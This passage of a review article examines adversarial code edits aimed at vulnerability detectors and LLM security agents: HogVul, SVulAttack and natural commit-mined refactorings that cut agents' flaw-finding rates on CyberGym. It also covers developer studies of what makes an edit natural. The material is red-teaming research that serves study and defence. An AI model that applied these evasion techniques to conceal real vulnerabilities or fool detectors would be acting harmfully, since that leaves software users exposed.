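Two other attacks published in 2026 have the same goal as AdvCodeGen. *HogVul*, by Yang, He and colleagues (2026), who are a different team from the one behind ALERT, combines renaming with rule-based changes to loops and conditions. It keeps 20 versions of a function and repeatedly moves each towards the most successful names found so far. When it stops making progress, it switches between renaming and restructuring. In one example it renames `copied` to `total_read` and turns `while (1)` into `for (;;)`, both of which look ordinary.

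*Shield broken* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SVulAttack, which needs only the label the detector outputs. The attack's targets include commercial models such as GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4, and it fooled LineVul in 49.0% of cases.

| Evidence of realism | AdvCodeGen | HogVul | SVulAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 95–100% of 160 separate exercises; none reported for the attacked functions | None reported | Not stated in the abstract |
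| Behaviour tests | 91–100% of the same exercises; none reported for the attacked functions | None reported | Not stated in the abstract |
| Proof that the flaw remains | None reported | None reported | Not stated in the abstract |
| Similarity to the original | None reported | CodeBLEU of 0.80–0.96 | Not stated in the abstract |
| Human ratings | None reported | None reported | Not stated in the abstract |

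CodeBLEU scores the similarity of two pieces of code from 0 to 1. It gives equal weight to four measures, which are shared word sequences, the same comparison with extra weight on keywords, matching syntax trees and matching data flow. A high score means that little has changed, not that the code looks natural. In Yang, He and colleagues' tests, DIP, an attack that inserts dead code, scored between 0.86 and 0.99, higher than HogVul in eight of nine comparisons. ALERT scored only 0.29 to 0.53. Its lowest scores are hard to explain because it only renames variables, so the syntax and data-flow measures should have contributed about 0.5 on their own.

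The one indirect measure of how AdvCodeGen's code looks comes from a classifier that Jung and colleagues trained to tell it from the original functions. The classifier was right 82% to 84% of the time, so the rewritten code has recognisable patterns, though a human reviewer might not notice them.

The success rates of the three attacks are not comparable. HogVul reached 89.71% against CodeBERT on the Devign data, far above AdvCodeGen's result, but HogVul's main figures count false alarms as well as missed flaws. Results for the same attack also vary widely between studies. On this detector and dataset, ALERT succeeded in 78.35% of cases in Yang, He and colleagues' study but only 22.22% in Jung and colleagues'.

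## Transformations mined from commit histories and tested on AI agents

Zhu and colleagues took their edits from the changes developers make in a program's commit history. They had noticed that an AI agent could find a flaw in one commit and miss it in the next, even though the program still did the same thing and had the same flaw. Their example is Mongoose, an embedded web server and network stack, but they saw this in several kinds of software and with several kinds of flaw.

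A single pair of commits is weak evidence because agents vary from run to run. An agent that finds a flaw in 63% of its attempts will miss it in 37%, even if the code doesn't change. Zhu and colleagues also started from cases where the agent had succeeded, so the result could only stay the same or get worse.

Still, if ordinary development can accidentally hide a flaw from an agent, a project's owners could hide one deliberately to gain time to fix it before an attacker's agent finds it.

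### From commits to a list of edits

The edits come from CommitPackFT, a dataset of GitHub commits. Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues compiled it in *OctoPack* (2023) to train language models to follow instructions about code. Zhu and colleagues used 1,196 of its commits in C and 851 in C++.

A language model described what the developer had done in each commit, using at most three short phrases. Each phrase had to name an action, a piece of code and a purpose, and leave out anything specific to the project. "Move a repeated calculation out of a loop to save time" would qualify. The model skipped commits that only corrected typos, reworded comments, renamed things, or added a test or a new file.

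Zhu and colleagues then clustered similar phrases into 48 categories and used 21 of them. Eleven change a program's structure, six are meant to make it more robust, and four to make it faster. These are nine of the 21:

| Edit | What changes | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extract shared logic | Repeated code moves into one helper function | 1,878 |
| Nested branches to guard clauses | A function deals with special cases first and returns early | 2,223 |
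| Raw pointer to RAII | Objects free their memory automatically | 368 |
| Rename with alias | Something gets a new name, and the old name still works | 7,215 |
| Check before memory operations | The program checks sizes or pointers before it uses memory | 830 |
| Fixed buffer to container | An array of fixed size becomes a container that tracks its own size | 311 |
| Lock shared state | Only one thread at a time can use shared data | 770 |
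| Hoist loop invariant | A calculation that never changes moves out of a loop | 358 |
| Reorder data layout | The fields of a data structure change places | 154 |

This harmless function shows the change to guard clauses:

```c
/* original */
int ticket_price(int age, int is_member) {
    if (age >= 0) {
        if (is_member) {
            return 8;
        } else {
            return 12;
        }
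    } else {
        return -1;
    }
}

/* with guard clauses */
int ticket_price(int age, int is_member) {
    if (age < 0) {
        return -1;
    }
    if (is_member) {
        return 8;
    }
    return 12;
}
```

Simple rewriting rules can't make most of these edits, because the right change depends on how the rest of the project uses the code. Zhu and colleagues had a coding agent apply them, then checked each result by running the project's tests and replaying the original proof-of-concept input. The replay is the main improvement over AdvCodeGen. They also reset the modification date of every edited file so that the agent under test couldn't use the dates to identify the changes.

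### Finding a flaw without a description

The tasks come from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service found the flaws by feeding the programs huge numbers of random inputs. CyberGym compiles each program with sanitizers, which are added checks that crash the program as soon as it misuses memory. The median codebase has 387,491 lines in 1,117 files, but the median repair changes only seven lines.

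CyberGym has four levels of difficulty. At level 0, which Zhu and colleagues used, the agent gets only the code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, level 2 adds a record of the crash, and level 3 adds the developers' repair.

Most published scores are for level 1. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst considers that level saturated, with several companies claiming more than 90%. An August 2026 scoreboard reproduced by TrendAI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5%. Level 0 has more room for improvement. In 2025, an agent running GPT-4.1 succeeded on only 3.5% of its tasks. The benchmark's developers have since released a successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which also tests whether agents can repair the vulnerabilities they find.

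An agent that fails at level 0 may still have found a flaw other than the intended one, because its instructions are to stop as soon as the program crashes. In their original tests, Wang and colleagues counted 759 inputs that crashed even the repaired version of a program. CyberGym treats these as failures.

### Success rates for six agents

Zhu and colleagues tested six combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model search files and run commands. Each attempt had a budget of $2.

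| Model | Harness | Original code | After one natural edit, mean of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 53.3% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Mean | | 32.8% | 20.4% |

Success fell in 114 of the 126 edit-agent pairs, stayed the same in seven and rose in five. The two agents that did best on the original code lost the largest share of their successes, about 40% each, but they still beat the other four on the edited code. Each model ran in only one harness, so the results can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. Claude Mythos 5.2 was not among the six agents, although the abstract names it as one that these edits can confuse.

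### Ten tasks behind the rates

The paper doesn't state how many tasks these rates cover. According to its appendices, Zhu and colleagues selected 186 CyberGym tasks, each from a different project, to represent the whole benchmark. The appendices also report how many lines each edit changed, measured on 17 or 18 codebases per edit.

The success rates fit a smaller number of tasks. All six original rates are multiples of one thirtieth, or about 3.3 percentage points, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 63.3% would be 19 successes in 30 attempts. In a side experiment on four tasks, the rates are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests three attempts per task. With three attempts per task, 30 attempts would cover ten tasks.

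The rates for five of the edits are consistent with even fewer attempts. Those for "class to plain struct", for example, fit 18 attempts, or six tasks. The coding agent may have been unable to make this edit in the other four programs, or the results may have failed the checks. But Zhu and colleagues compare these rates with the original rate for all ten tasks. Depending on which tasks GPT-5.6 Sol's 19 original successes came from, its original rate on those six could be anywhere from 39% to 100%. Its rate of 55.6% after the edit therefore doesn't show whether the edit made any difference.

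Chance variation between runs can't explain the fall. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol up to nine times on the original code and on six of the edits. Its rate on the original code stayed between 62% and 65%, and the average gap between original and edited code stayed at about 33 to 35 points.

By the same arithmetic, the six agents made about 3,600 attempts on edited code, but all of them were on the same ten flaws. This is good evidence that the edits hurt the agents' performance on those ten, but much weaker evidence about software in general. There is also too little data to rank the 21 edits, since a difference between 30% and 40% is only three attempts.

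### Edits that also make code safer

"Raw pointer to RAII" caused the largest relative drop in success, averaging 62.7% across the six agents, followed by "fixed buffer to container" at 57.9%. Each figure is based on fewer than ten tasks. RAII is a C++ practice in which an object frees its memory automatically when the program has finished with it, so the programmer can't forget to free it or free it twice. A container that tracks its own size makes it easier to avoid writing past its end. Developers use both to prevent memory errors, the kind of flaw CyberGym contains.

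The agents may therefore have failed more often partly because the code had become safer. Replaying the original input proves only that one way of triggering the flaw still works. If many inputs triggered the flaw before the edit and only a few do afterwards, the task has become harder even for an agent that the edit doesn't confuse. Fuzzing both versions and comparing how often they crash would show whether this happened.

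Safer code can't be the whole explanation, because "extract abstract base", which moves features shared by several classes into a common parent class, caused a drop of 55.7%. The number of lines an edit changed wasn't strongly linked to its effect either.

"Lock shared state" had the smallest average effect, a drop of 4.0%, because it affected the agents so differently. It raised Claude Sonnet 5 from 16.7% to 26.7% and Claude Opus 5 from 26.7% to 30.0%, but cut GPT-5.6 Sol from 63.3% to 30.0%. The other three increases were all for GLM-5.3, which originally had only three successes. Its rise from 10.0% to 16.7% after "class to plain struct" is consistent with three successes in 18 attempts instead of three in 30, so it may have done no better than before on the tasks that remained.

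### Natural and synthetic edits compared

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on six edits that earlier studies of code models had often used, which they call synthetic:

| Version of the code | GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| Reformatted | 66.7% |
| `if`–`else` to `switch` | 65.0% |
| Comments removed | 58.3% |
| Dead code inserted | 53.3% |
| Loops to recursion | 31.6% |
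| Identifiers renamed | 23.3% |
| Mean of the six synthetic edits | 49.7% |
| Mean of the 21 natural edits | 36.8% |

On average the natural edits did more harm, but the synthetic average combines two very damaging edits with four that made little difference. Renaming identifiers hurt GPT-5.6 Sol more than any of the 21 natural edits, the most damaging of which left it at 25.0%. Replacing loops with functions that call themselves (recursion) hurt it more than 15 of the 21. Without reformatting and comment removal, which hardly change the code, the synthetic average would have been 43.3%.

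"Synthetic" is also an odd label for renaming, because developers rename things all the time. Renaming is missing from the list of natural transformations partly because the model that labelled the commits had instructions to skip renames. "Rename with alias" is on the list, but it keeps the old name available. The tested renaming was unnatural because it used confusing names. Renaming with plausible names, as ALERT tries to do, would have been a useful addition to the comparison.

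### Combined edits, bigger budgets and more reasoning

Real projects change in many ways at once, so Zhu and colleagues also applied several edits in a row and replayed the proof-of-concept input after each one. They combined "extract shared logic", "check return value" and "hoist loop invariant". GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate averaged 34.4% with one of these edits, 26.7% with two and 20.0% with all three.

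Each added edit helped the defender, but by less than the one before, probably because the edits hide some of the same flaws. A single edit left the agent with about 54% of its original success rate. If the effects had been independent, two edits would have left it with a success rate of about 19%, and three with about 10%.

Combining edits also cancelled the gains from "lock shared state". Adding "function to template" to it cut Claude Opus 5's rate to 16.7% and Claude Sonnet 5's to 10.0%, both lower than on the original code.

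A bigger budget helped GPT-5.6 Sol only a little. Its success rate on the original code stopped rising at $2 per attempt, while on code with one of the six edits chosen for these tests it kept improving up to $4, then levelled off at around 41.7%. If every attempt cost the full $2, the edits would raise the average cost of a success, at the main test's rates, from about $3.16 to $5.43. An attacker could afford that for a single program, though it would add up across thousands. The plateau is the stronger result for a defender, because it suggests that the agent would still miss some of the hidden flaws if an attacker spent more on each attempt.

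More reasoning didn't restore the lost performance either. With the budget fixed at $2, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the original code rose from 20.0% with no reasoning to 63.3% at the "high" setting, then fell to 58.3% at the maximum, probably because reasoning used up the budget. Its best rate on the edited code was 33.2%.

Zhu and colleagues examined 109 failed runs on edited versions of six tasks that the agent had solved in their original form. The agent ran out of budget in only 20% of them. In the rest, it produced an input that did not trigger the flaw and stopped with budget left. The failed runs averaged 7,091 output tokens, compared with 8,685 for successful runs on the original code.

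### Edits in reverse

Most of the natural edits are improvements, such as moving repeated code into one function. Zhu and colleagues applied four of them backwards, on four tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol had an original success rate of 50.0%:

| Edit | Applied forwards | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Extract shared logic | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Nested branches to guard clauses | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Platform or version branch | 25.0% | 0.0% |
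| Hoist loop invariant | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Every reversed edit lowered the success rate, and three of the four lowered it more than their forward versions did. The samples are tiny, since 8.3% is one success in 12 attempts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the harm depends more on the edit than on its direction, which gives defenders more edits to choose from.

It is also unclear from this result whether naturalness has much to do with the harm. Developers sometimes copy a shared function back into the places that call it, but seldom throughout a project. If edits in both directions hurt the agent's performance, the original version may simply have been unusually easy for it.

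One reason could be that Zhu and colleagues used tasks that an agent had already solved in their original form. If each version of a program is easy or hard for an agent more or less at random, tasks chosen because the original was easy would look harder after almost any substantial edit. Repeating the runs wouldn't remove this bias, because it comes from the choice of program rather than luck in a particular attempt. A fairer test would choose tasks without looking at the results, or start from edited versions that the agent had solved and try the originals.

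Memorization could have a similar effect. All of CyberGym's flaws became public by April 2025, so the models may have seen the original code, and perhaps the repair, in training. Wang and colleagues tested four older models for memorization and found no significant difference between flaws that became public before and after the models' training data ended. But Anthropic's tests showed that newer models can recall many old bugs without seeing any code. Reformatting the code and removing comments did not hurt the agent's performance, which counts against memorization, at least if the agent relied on remembering the exact text. Repeating the experiment on flaws discovered after the models' training would help show whether memorization played a part.

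### An agent that rewrites the code first

When GPT-5.6 Sol was told which kind of edit the defenders had used and could rewrite the code before searching it, it regained 25.9 percentage points on synthetic edits but only 3.5 on natural ones. The paper gives the rewriting budget as $8 in one place and $6 in another, both at least three times the search budget.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the agent when it knew nothing about the defence and when it knew only that someone had hardened the code. The natural edits remained effective in all three cases.

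This is the study's best evidence for realism, because renaming had been the most damaging edit until the agent could prepare for it. However, the agent's rewriting may itself have made flaws harder to find, since it is a large edit and the reversed edits suggest that large edits can have this effect whatever their purpose. Having the agent rewrite the original code the same way would show how much the rewriting alone hurts detection.

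An attacker may also not need to undo anything, because open-source projects publish their history and an agent could search an older version that still contains the flaw. Judging by the Mongoose example, searching several versions might help, since an agent may miss the flaw in one and find it in another. If two searches each had an independent 36.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed 60% of the time, almost as often as a single search of the original code.

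Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study of repair agents in which one agent searched a project's history for a related fix and reproduced it almost line for line. In the adaptive test, however, the agent received only the edited codebase, so the defence seems better suited to programs whose earlier versions attackers can't get.

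### How natural the edits are

The argument for calling these edits natural is that they come from real commits. Zhu and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the edited code, whereas Yang and colleagues did for ALERT.

The edits are also far larger than the commits they come from. For CommitPackFT, Muennighoff and colleagues kept only commits that changed a single file and whose before and after versions totaled at most 768 tokens, enough for a file of a few dozen lines. In the experiments, the median number of lines changed ranged from 154 to 7,215, depending on the kind of edit, and "Rename with alias" affected a median of 102.5 files. Developers do make changes this large, but the small commits in CommitPackFT don't show how. The dataset also ends in 2016, so it misses a decade of changes in programming practice.

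Even a familiar kind of edit can have an unlikely result. Adding checks before memory operations changed a median of 830 lines in 53 files. A developer who added checks throughout a program could well have fixed the flaw along the way, but the experiment keeps only the cases in which the flaw survived.

Developers' commits often change what a program does. For example, around a fifth of the Python commits in CommitPackFT fix bugs. The clustering shows which kinds of change recur but not whether they preserve behaviour, so that has to be checked afterwards. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of those checks and call for edits that are safe by construction.

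The Northwestern study shows how much such checks can miss. The researchers asked agents to repair 112 real security bugs, then ran the tests that the projects' maintainers had written for their own repairs. A third of the patches by Claude Opus 4.7 that stopped the crash failed those tests. Help Net Security describes two possible patches for a bug in the programming language PHP. Both passed PHP's existing tests, but one rejected calls that PHP should accept. Zhu and colleagues also relied on a project's own tests and a single crashing input, so they could have missed a similar change in behaviour.

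Three of the 21 edits are especially hard to check in this way. Running a loop in parallel, replacing blocking calls with asynchronous ones and adding locks all affect the order in which parts of a program run. A mistake may show up only when two operations overlap, and a test suite can pass many times before that happens. A defender who made these edits throughout a working program to hide a flaw could introduce another.

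## How developers judged eighteen common transformations

In *Evaluating Program Repair with Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2024), Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues asked experienced developers what "natural" means, then had ten others judge more than a thousand edits. They later revised the study for a journal as *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2025). The user studies of ALERT, CODA and NatGVD let the raters decide what "natural" meant, and Zhu and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge their edited code.

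They studied automated program repair, in which a tool receives faulty code and writes a patch. But the edits they tested include renaming, loop conversion and reversed `if` statements, which researchers also use to attack vulnerability detectors.

### What four senior developers meant by "natural"

The four interviewees had 6 to 22 years of experience. Three were unsure what it meant for an edit to be "natural", so the interviewers asked each interviewee which properties of an edit mattered and whether they agreed with the properties that earlier interviewees had named.

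Two of the researchers sorted the answers into 20 themes, such as naming conventions and the complexity of control flow. They grouped these under four headings: coding conventions, readability, appropriateness and the use of resources at run time. All four interviewees had mentioned conventions and readability, while only one had raised the other two, so the researchers dropped those. By the resulting definition, an edit is unnatural if it does at least one of these things:

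- It makes the original code harder to read.
- It breaks the original code's conventions.

The definition is based on only four people, and their agreement was partly prompted. Still, the criteria give raters something specific to check. Raters also compare the edit with the code it changes, so an edit doesn't count as unnatural just because the function was already ugly.

The criteria don't cover whether a developer would have any reason to make the edit. They also don't cover how often developers make such edits, which is what Zhu and colleagues relied on to call an edit natural.

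The two criteria can also conflict. In one example, Le-Cong and colleagues label the result of renaming `ctxt` to `context` unnatural, yet describe the new name as more meaningful. Both judgments can be true if the rest of the project uses `ctxt`.

### The survey of ten developers

The edits came from 18 rules that earlier studies had used. Two rename variables, seven rewrite expressions and nine restructure statements. One of the renaming rules shortens a name to its first letter, and the other uses ALERT's method. Le-Cong and colleagues applied the rules to faulty code from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects.

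The ten developers had one to seven years of experience, and five of them judged each edit. They saw the original and edited code together and could look at the surrounding method, file and project, which gave them far more context than raters had in the earlier studies. They used a four-point scale to rate how much they agreed that the edit reduced readability and that it broke conventions. Even weak agreement with either statement counted as a vote for "unnatural". The researchers accepted a verdict if at least four of the five developers gave it, and otherwise treated the edit as disputed.

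| Kind of edit | Number | Natural | Unnatural | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 906 | 61.5% | 15.8% | 22.7% |
| Expressions | 155 | 67.1% | 7.1% | 25.8% |
| Statements | 117 | 27.4% | 62.4% | 10.2% |
| All | 1,178 | 58.8% | 19.3% | 21.9% |

These counts are from the 2024 version, which covers 225 bugs. The journal version's abstract, reproduced in Le-Cong's announcement *Accepted Paper by ACM TOSEM* (2025), gives the same totals, but the revised text counts 1,098 edits on 220 bugs. The shares hardly change, at 58.4% natural, 19.5% unnatural and 22.1% disputed. The repair-tool results below come from the revised text.

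More than three quarters of the edits were renamings, so the overall figure of 58.8% mostly reflects what the developers thought of new names. Their verdict on restructured statements was much harsher. One unnatural edit reversed the branches of an `if` statement in a function that compares two values. This invented example has the same shape:

```java
/* original */
if (order == null) {
    return 0;
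} else if (order.isGift()) {
    return giftPrice(order);
} else {
    return order.price();
}

/* branches reversed */
if (!(order == null)) {
    if (order.isGift()) {
        return giftPrice(order);
    } else {
        return order.price();
    }
} else {
    return 0;
}
```

The original handles a missing order first, then the other cases. The new version adds a "not" and a level of nesting, and leaves the simplest case until last. Four of the five raters said the real edit made the code harder to read.

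This is the same edit as NatGVD's condition negation, which all ten of Rath and colleagues' participants had found natural in a short fragment. The same rule can therefore seem natural in one function but not in another, depending on what the branches contain.

All five raters also rejected an edit that split a loop's condition into four variables called `current`, `tmp`, `result` and `b`. The edit resembles NatGVD's assignment splitting. It also appears to change the program's behavior, because the new variables are set once, before the loop starts, whereas the original checks its condition on every pass. In the revised version, Le-Cong and colleagues ran each project's tests to check that the outcomes stayed the same.

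### How far the raters agreed

At least four of the five raters agreed on 78.1% of the edits. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, because there were only two possible verdicts and about 65% of all votes were for "natural". If five people voted at random in that proportion, at least four would agree on about 48% of the edits.

Le-Cong and colleagues also report Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance. It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. If P is the share of pairs of raters who agreed, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

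κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

The published vote counts give P = 0.690 and Pₑ = 0.546, so κ = 0.144 / 0.454, or about 0.32. Le-Cong and colleagues describe this as fair agreement. Even with written criteria and plenty of context, the developers often disagreed about whether an edit was natural.

Nearly all the disputed edits leaned towards "unnatural". Three of the five raters chose that label for 240 of them, and only 18 had a majority for "natural". If a simple majority had been enough, the unnatural share would have been 39.6% instead of 19.3%. The figure of 18 is strangely low, since 344 edits had exactly four votes for "natural", and the study doesn't explain the gap.

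The raters also spent an average of only about 15 seconds on a renaming and 18 seconds on a restructured statement, which is too little time to study the rest of a file. A maintainer who knew the project might notice broken conventions that the raters missed.

### What unnatural edits did to the results

Le-Cong and colleagues used the edits to test seven repair tools. They told each tool where the fault was and scored its patch. A patch got 0 if it failed to compile or failed the tests, 1 if it passed the tests but was wrong, and 2 if two researchers independently judged it correct. They counted an edit as changing a tool's result if the score rose or fell.

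Natural edits caused only 52.4% of these changes. Unnatural edits caused 24.6%, which Le-Cong and colleagues call false alarms because developers would rarely write such code. Disputed edits caused the remaining 23.0%.

The 52.4% figure is less alarming than it seems, because only 58.4% of the edits were natural. If every tool received every edit, an unnatural edit was about 1.4 times as likely to change a result as a natural one. Unnatural edits therefore made the tools look less stable than they were, but natural edits changed many results too.

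The next table shows the relative drop in the number of bugs for which each tool produced a plausible patch (one that passes the tests) or a correct patch. Plausible patches here include the correct ones.

| Repair tool | Correct, all edits | Correct, natural edits | Plausible, all edits | Plausible, natural edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardRepair | 35.6% | 28.6% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| SequenceR | 31.4% | 29.7% | 19.0% | 17.0% |
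| SelfAPR | 25.5% | 22.5% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| RepairLLaMA | 23.2% | 23.1% | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| AlphaRepair | 17.9% | 11.8% | 7.7% | 2.9% |
| Recoder | 14.0% | 6.5% | 10.4% | 4.3% |
| InCoder | 9.0% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |

The percentages seem slightly too large, because they use the lower rate after the edits as their base. For example, SelfAPR's rate of correct patches fell from 14.7% to 12.0% under natural edits, a drop of 18.4% from the original rate, but the table lists 22.5%.

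Excluding unnatural edits made every tool look more robust, but by very different amounts. The drop in correct patches barely changed for RepairLLaMA but shrank from 9.0% to 1.5% for InCoder. The tool that lost the largest share of plausible patches was SelfAPR when all edits were counted and SequenceR when only natural edits were. The ranking of the tools otherwise changed little, so the unnatural edits mainly distorted the size of the differences between them.

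Natural edits can still change which tool repairs more bugs. On the original code, RewardRepair correctly repaired 19.6% of bugs and InCoder 16.2%. After natural edits, InCoder repaired 15.9% and RewardRepair 15.2%. (The paper's text names SelfAPR as the tool InCoder overtook, but the figures it gives match RewardRepair.) The original lead was only seven bugs out of 204, so the reversal is weak evidence about which tool is better.

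Edits sometimes improved the tools' results. Natural edits improved RepairLLaMA's results on 27 bugs and worsened them on 35. After `ctxt` was renamed to `context`, InCoder repaired a bug it had previously failed to fix.

Keeping only natural edits also narrows what a test covers. The number of bugs with at least one usable edit fell only from 220 to 204, but the number with a usable edit that restructures statements fell from 71 to 18. The filtered test suite therefore mostly tests renaming. Statement edits changed the results for up to 44.4% of the bugs they applied to, compared with up to 22.4% for renaming, so the filter removes many of the edits that are hardest for the tools.

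Renaming alone can still have a large effect. Rabbi and Yang (2026), in *HEJ-Robust*, used ALERT's method to rename one local variable in each of 100 faulty Java functions. The success rates of five repair models fell by 50.5% to 57.3%. (The published rates appear to divide the number of repaired bugs by the sum of that number and the total number of bugs. If so, the actual falls were slightly larger, such as from 33 repaired bugs to 14 for one model.) Renaming a function's parameters by the same method changed the rates by less than 6%, so how natural the new names were probably doesn't explain the large falls.

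Rabbi and Yang relied on ALERT's method to produce natural names and did not have anyone rate the names. In the survey, that method had replaced `v` with `V`, which breaks Java's naming convention.

### Measuring naturalness by predictability

The survey took about 60 working hours and cost around $800, so Le-Cong and colleagues looked for an automatic measure. They started from Hindle and colleagues' proposal that code, like human language, is repetitive and predictable. Programmers follow a strict syntax and write similar things in similar situations, so a statistical model can often predict what comes next. Hindle and colleagues found code even more repetitive than ordinary text.

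Cross-entropy measures how badly a model guesses. If a piece of code c consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, and the model gives each token a probability p based on the tokens before it, then

H(c) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

Cross-entropy is measured in bits per token. A token with a probability of one half counts as 1 bit, and one with a probability of one quarter counts as 2, so predictable code has a low cross-entropy. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) also uses perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would give the same cross-entropy.

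Suppose that a developer wrote `count = 0;` and an edit changed it to `L = 0;`. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Probability in original | Bits | Probability after edit | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1/16 | 4 | 1/256 | 8 |
| `=` | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `0` | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| `;` | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average | | 2 | | 3 |

The edit raises the cross-entropy from 2 bits to 3, and the perplexity from 4 to 8.

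Scoring only the edited version of each function failed, and natural edits even tended to have higher scores than unnatural ones. An edit usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so the score depends mainly on how predictable the original was. The correlation between the scores before and after an edit was between 0.96 and 0.99.

Le-Cong and colleagues therefore measure Relative Naturalness Changes (RNC). For an edit T that turns the code b into b′,

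RNC(T) = (H(b′) − H(b)) / H(b).

In the example, RNC is (3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5. Suppose a mild edit raises an unusual piece of code from 5 bits to 5.25. Its final score is worse than that of `L = 0;`, but its RNC is only 0.05, which correctly ranks the edit as milder.

### What an AUC of 0.7 means for a filter

To test the measure, Le-Cong and colleagues computed its AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unnatural edit scores higher than a randomly chosen natural one. A perfect measure has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. The result depended on which model supplied the probabilities:

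| Model | AUC, edited code only | AUC, RNC |
|---|---|---|
| Four-token statistical model | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| BLOOM | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Code Llama | 0.40 | 0.70 |

With Code Llama, RNC would put a natural and an unnatural edit in the right order about seven times out of ten. RNC is therefore a useful signal but would be a poor filter. Of the 855 edits on which the raters agreed, 214 (25%) were unnatural. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that removed half of the unnatural edits would also remove about 23% of the natural ones, and 18% of the remaining edits would be unnatural. Under the same assumption, a threshold that removed 80% of the unnatural edits would also remove more than half of the natural ones.

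These figures exclude disputed edits, which the filter would also have to handle in practice. RNC could not reliably separate disputed edits that leaned natural from those that leaned unnatural.

One weakness is that cross-entropy is an average over all tokens. In the example, a strange name adds 4 bits to a four-token line, which gives an RNC of 0.5. The same 4 bits in a 400-token function with the same starting score would give an RNC of only 0.005. A reader might find the name equally odd in both, so a single threshold is unlikely to suit short and long functions.

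Preferring predictable code carries another risk when testing vulnerability detectors, because an edit that accidentally repairs the flaw could get an excellent score. Ray and colleagues found that faulty code is less predictable than normal and becomes more predictable once someone fixes it. Improta and colleagues cite later research in which simple bugs could be as predictable as their fixes, so the effect isn't universal. But a tester who filters edits by RNC still needs to check separately that the flaw remains.

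Le-Cong and colleagues also used RNC to choose training data for RepairLLaMA. Adding the 20% of renamed examples that RNC rated most natural raised the share of patches that exactly matched the developers' own from 73.0% to 80.3% on original code, and from 27.5% to 30.3% on edited code. Adding all the renamed examples lowered the shares to 61.0% and 23.0%. The larger set had five times as many added examples, so the difference may be due to their number rather than their naturalness. Adding a random 20% would have separated the two explanations.

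### Natural compared with whose code

Cross-entropy depends on the code the model was trained on. The four-token model was trained on 16 Java projects, so it gives lower cross-entropy to code that resembles theirs. The choice of training code matters more now that, as Improta and colleagues note, AI models write or help to write a growing share of code. An edit that looks odd beside older human code might be ordinary in a codebase that an AI model helped to write, and vice versa.

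Improta and colleagues compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that AI models wrote from the same descriptions. The AI versions had about half as many lines and half the cyclomatic complexity. They were also more repetitive, and the models' styles resembled one another more than they resembled human code. After the researchers controlled for size, complexity did little to distinguish human from AI code, but predictability still distinguished them.

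The differences were much smaller in working projects. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments in which developers credited an AI tool. They matched 36,855 functions and other pieces of likely AI-written code with older, probably human-written code from the same projects. Many structural measurements differed, but only slightly. The AI-written files contained more comments, and 13.22% of their lines duplicated code in other files, compared with 26.62% for human-written files.

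Part of this similarity comes from the study's design. Mao and colleagues chose human-written code within 20% of the length of the AI-written code where they could, so large differences in length were unlikely to appear. Their search also relied on comments, which favours AI-written code that has them. Another plausible explanation, which they offer, is that developers revise a model's suggestions to fit the surrounding code. Improta and colleagues measured what models write from a description alone, whereas Mao and colleagues measured what developers kept. Mao and colleagues' results are closer to what a detector finds in a project whose developers review AI-written code, while Improta and colleagues' may be closer where developers accept it unchanged.

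Mao and colleagues' results also suggest that some dead code is natural, contrary to the usual view. They ran CodeQL on human-written and AI-written code, and the two most common kinds of warning concerned unused or ineffective code. These made up 51.0% of warnings for human-written code (roughly 7 per thousand lines) and 44.6% for AI-written code (roughly 4.5 per thousand lines). A block inside `if (0)` would still look strange, but unused variables are common in real projects.

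A language model used to score naturalness may rate code as predictable because similar models wrote it or because the code was in its training data. A model's edit, such as one of AdvCodeGen's, could then score as more natural than a developer's. Improta and colleagues used simple statistical models partly to avoid this problem.

The problem affects the interview criteria less because they compare an edit with the code it changes, regardless of who wrote that code. A predictability score could make a similar comparison if testers trained a small statistical model on the target project's recent code, which already contains that project's mix of human and AI contributions.

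## The EP-Shield study, in which a language model judged renamed code

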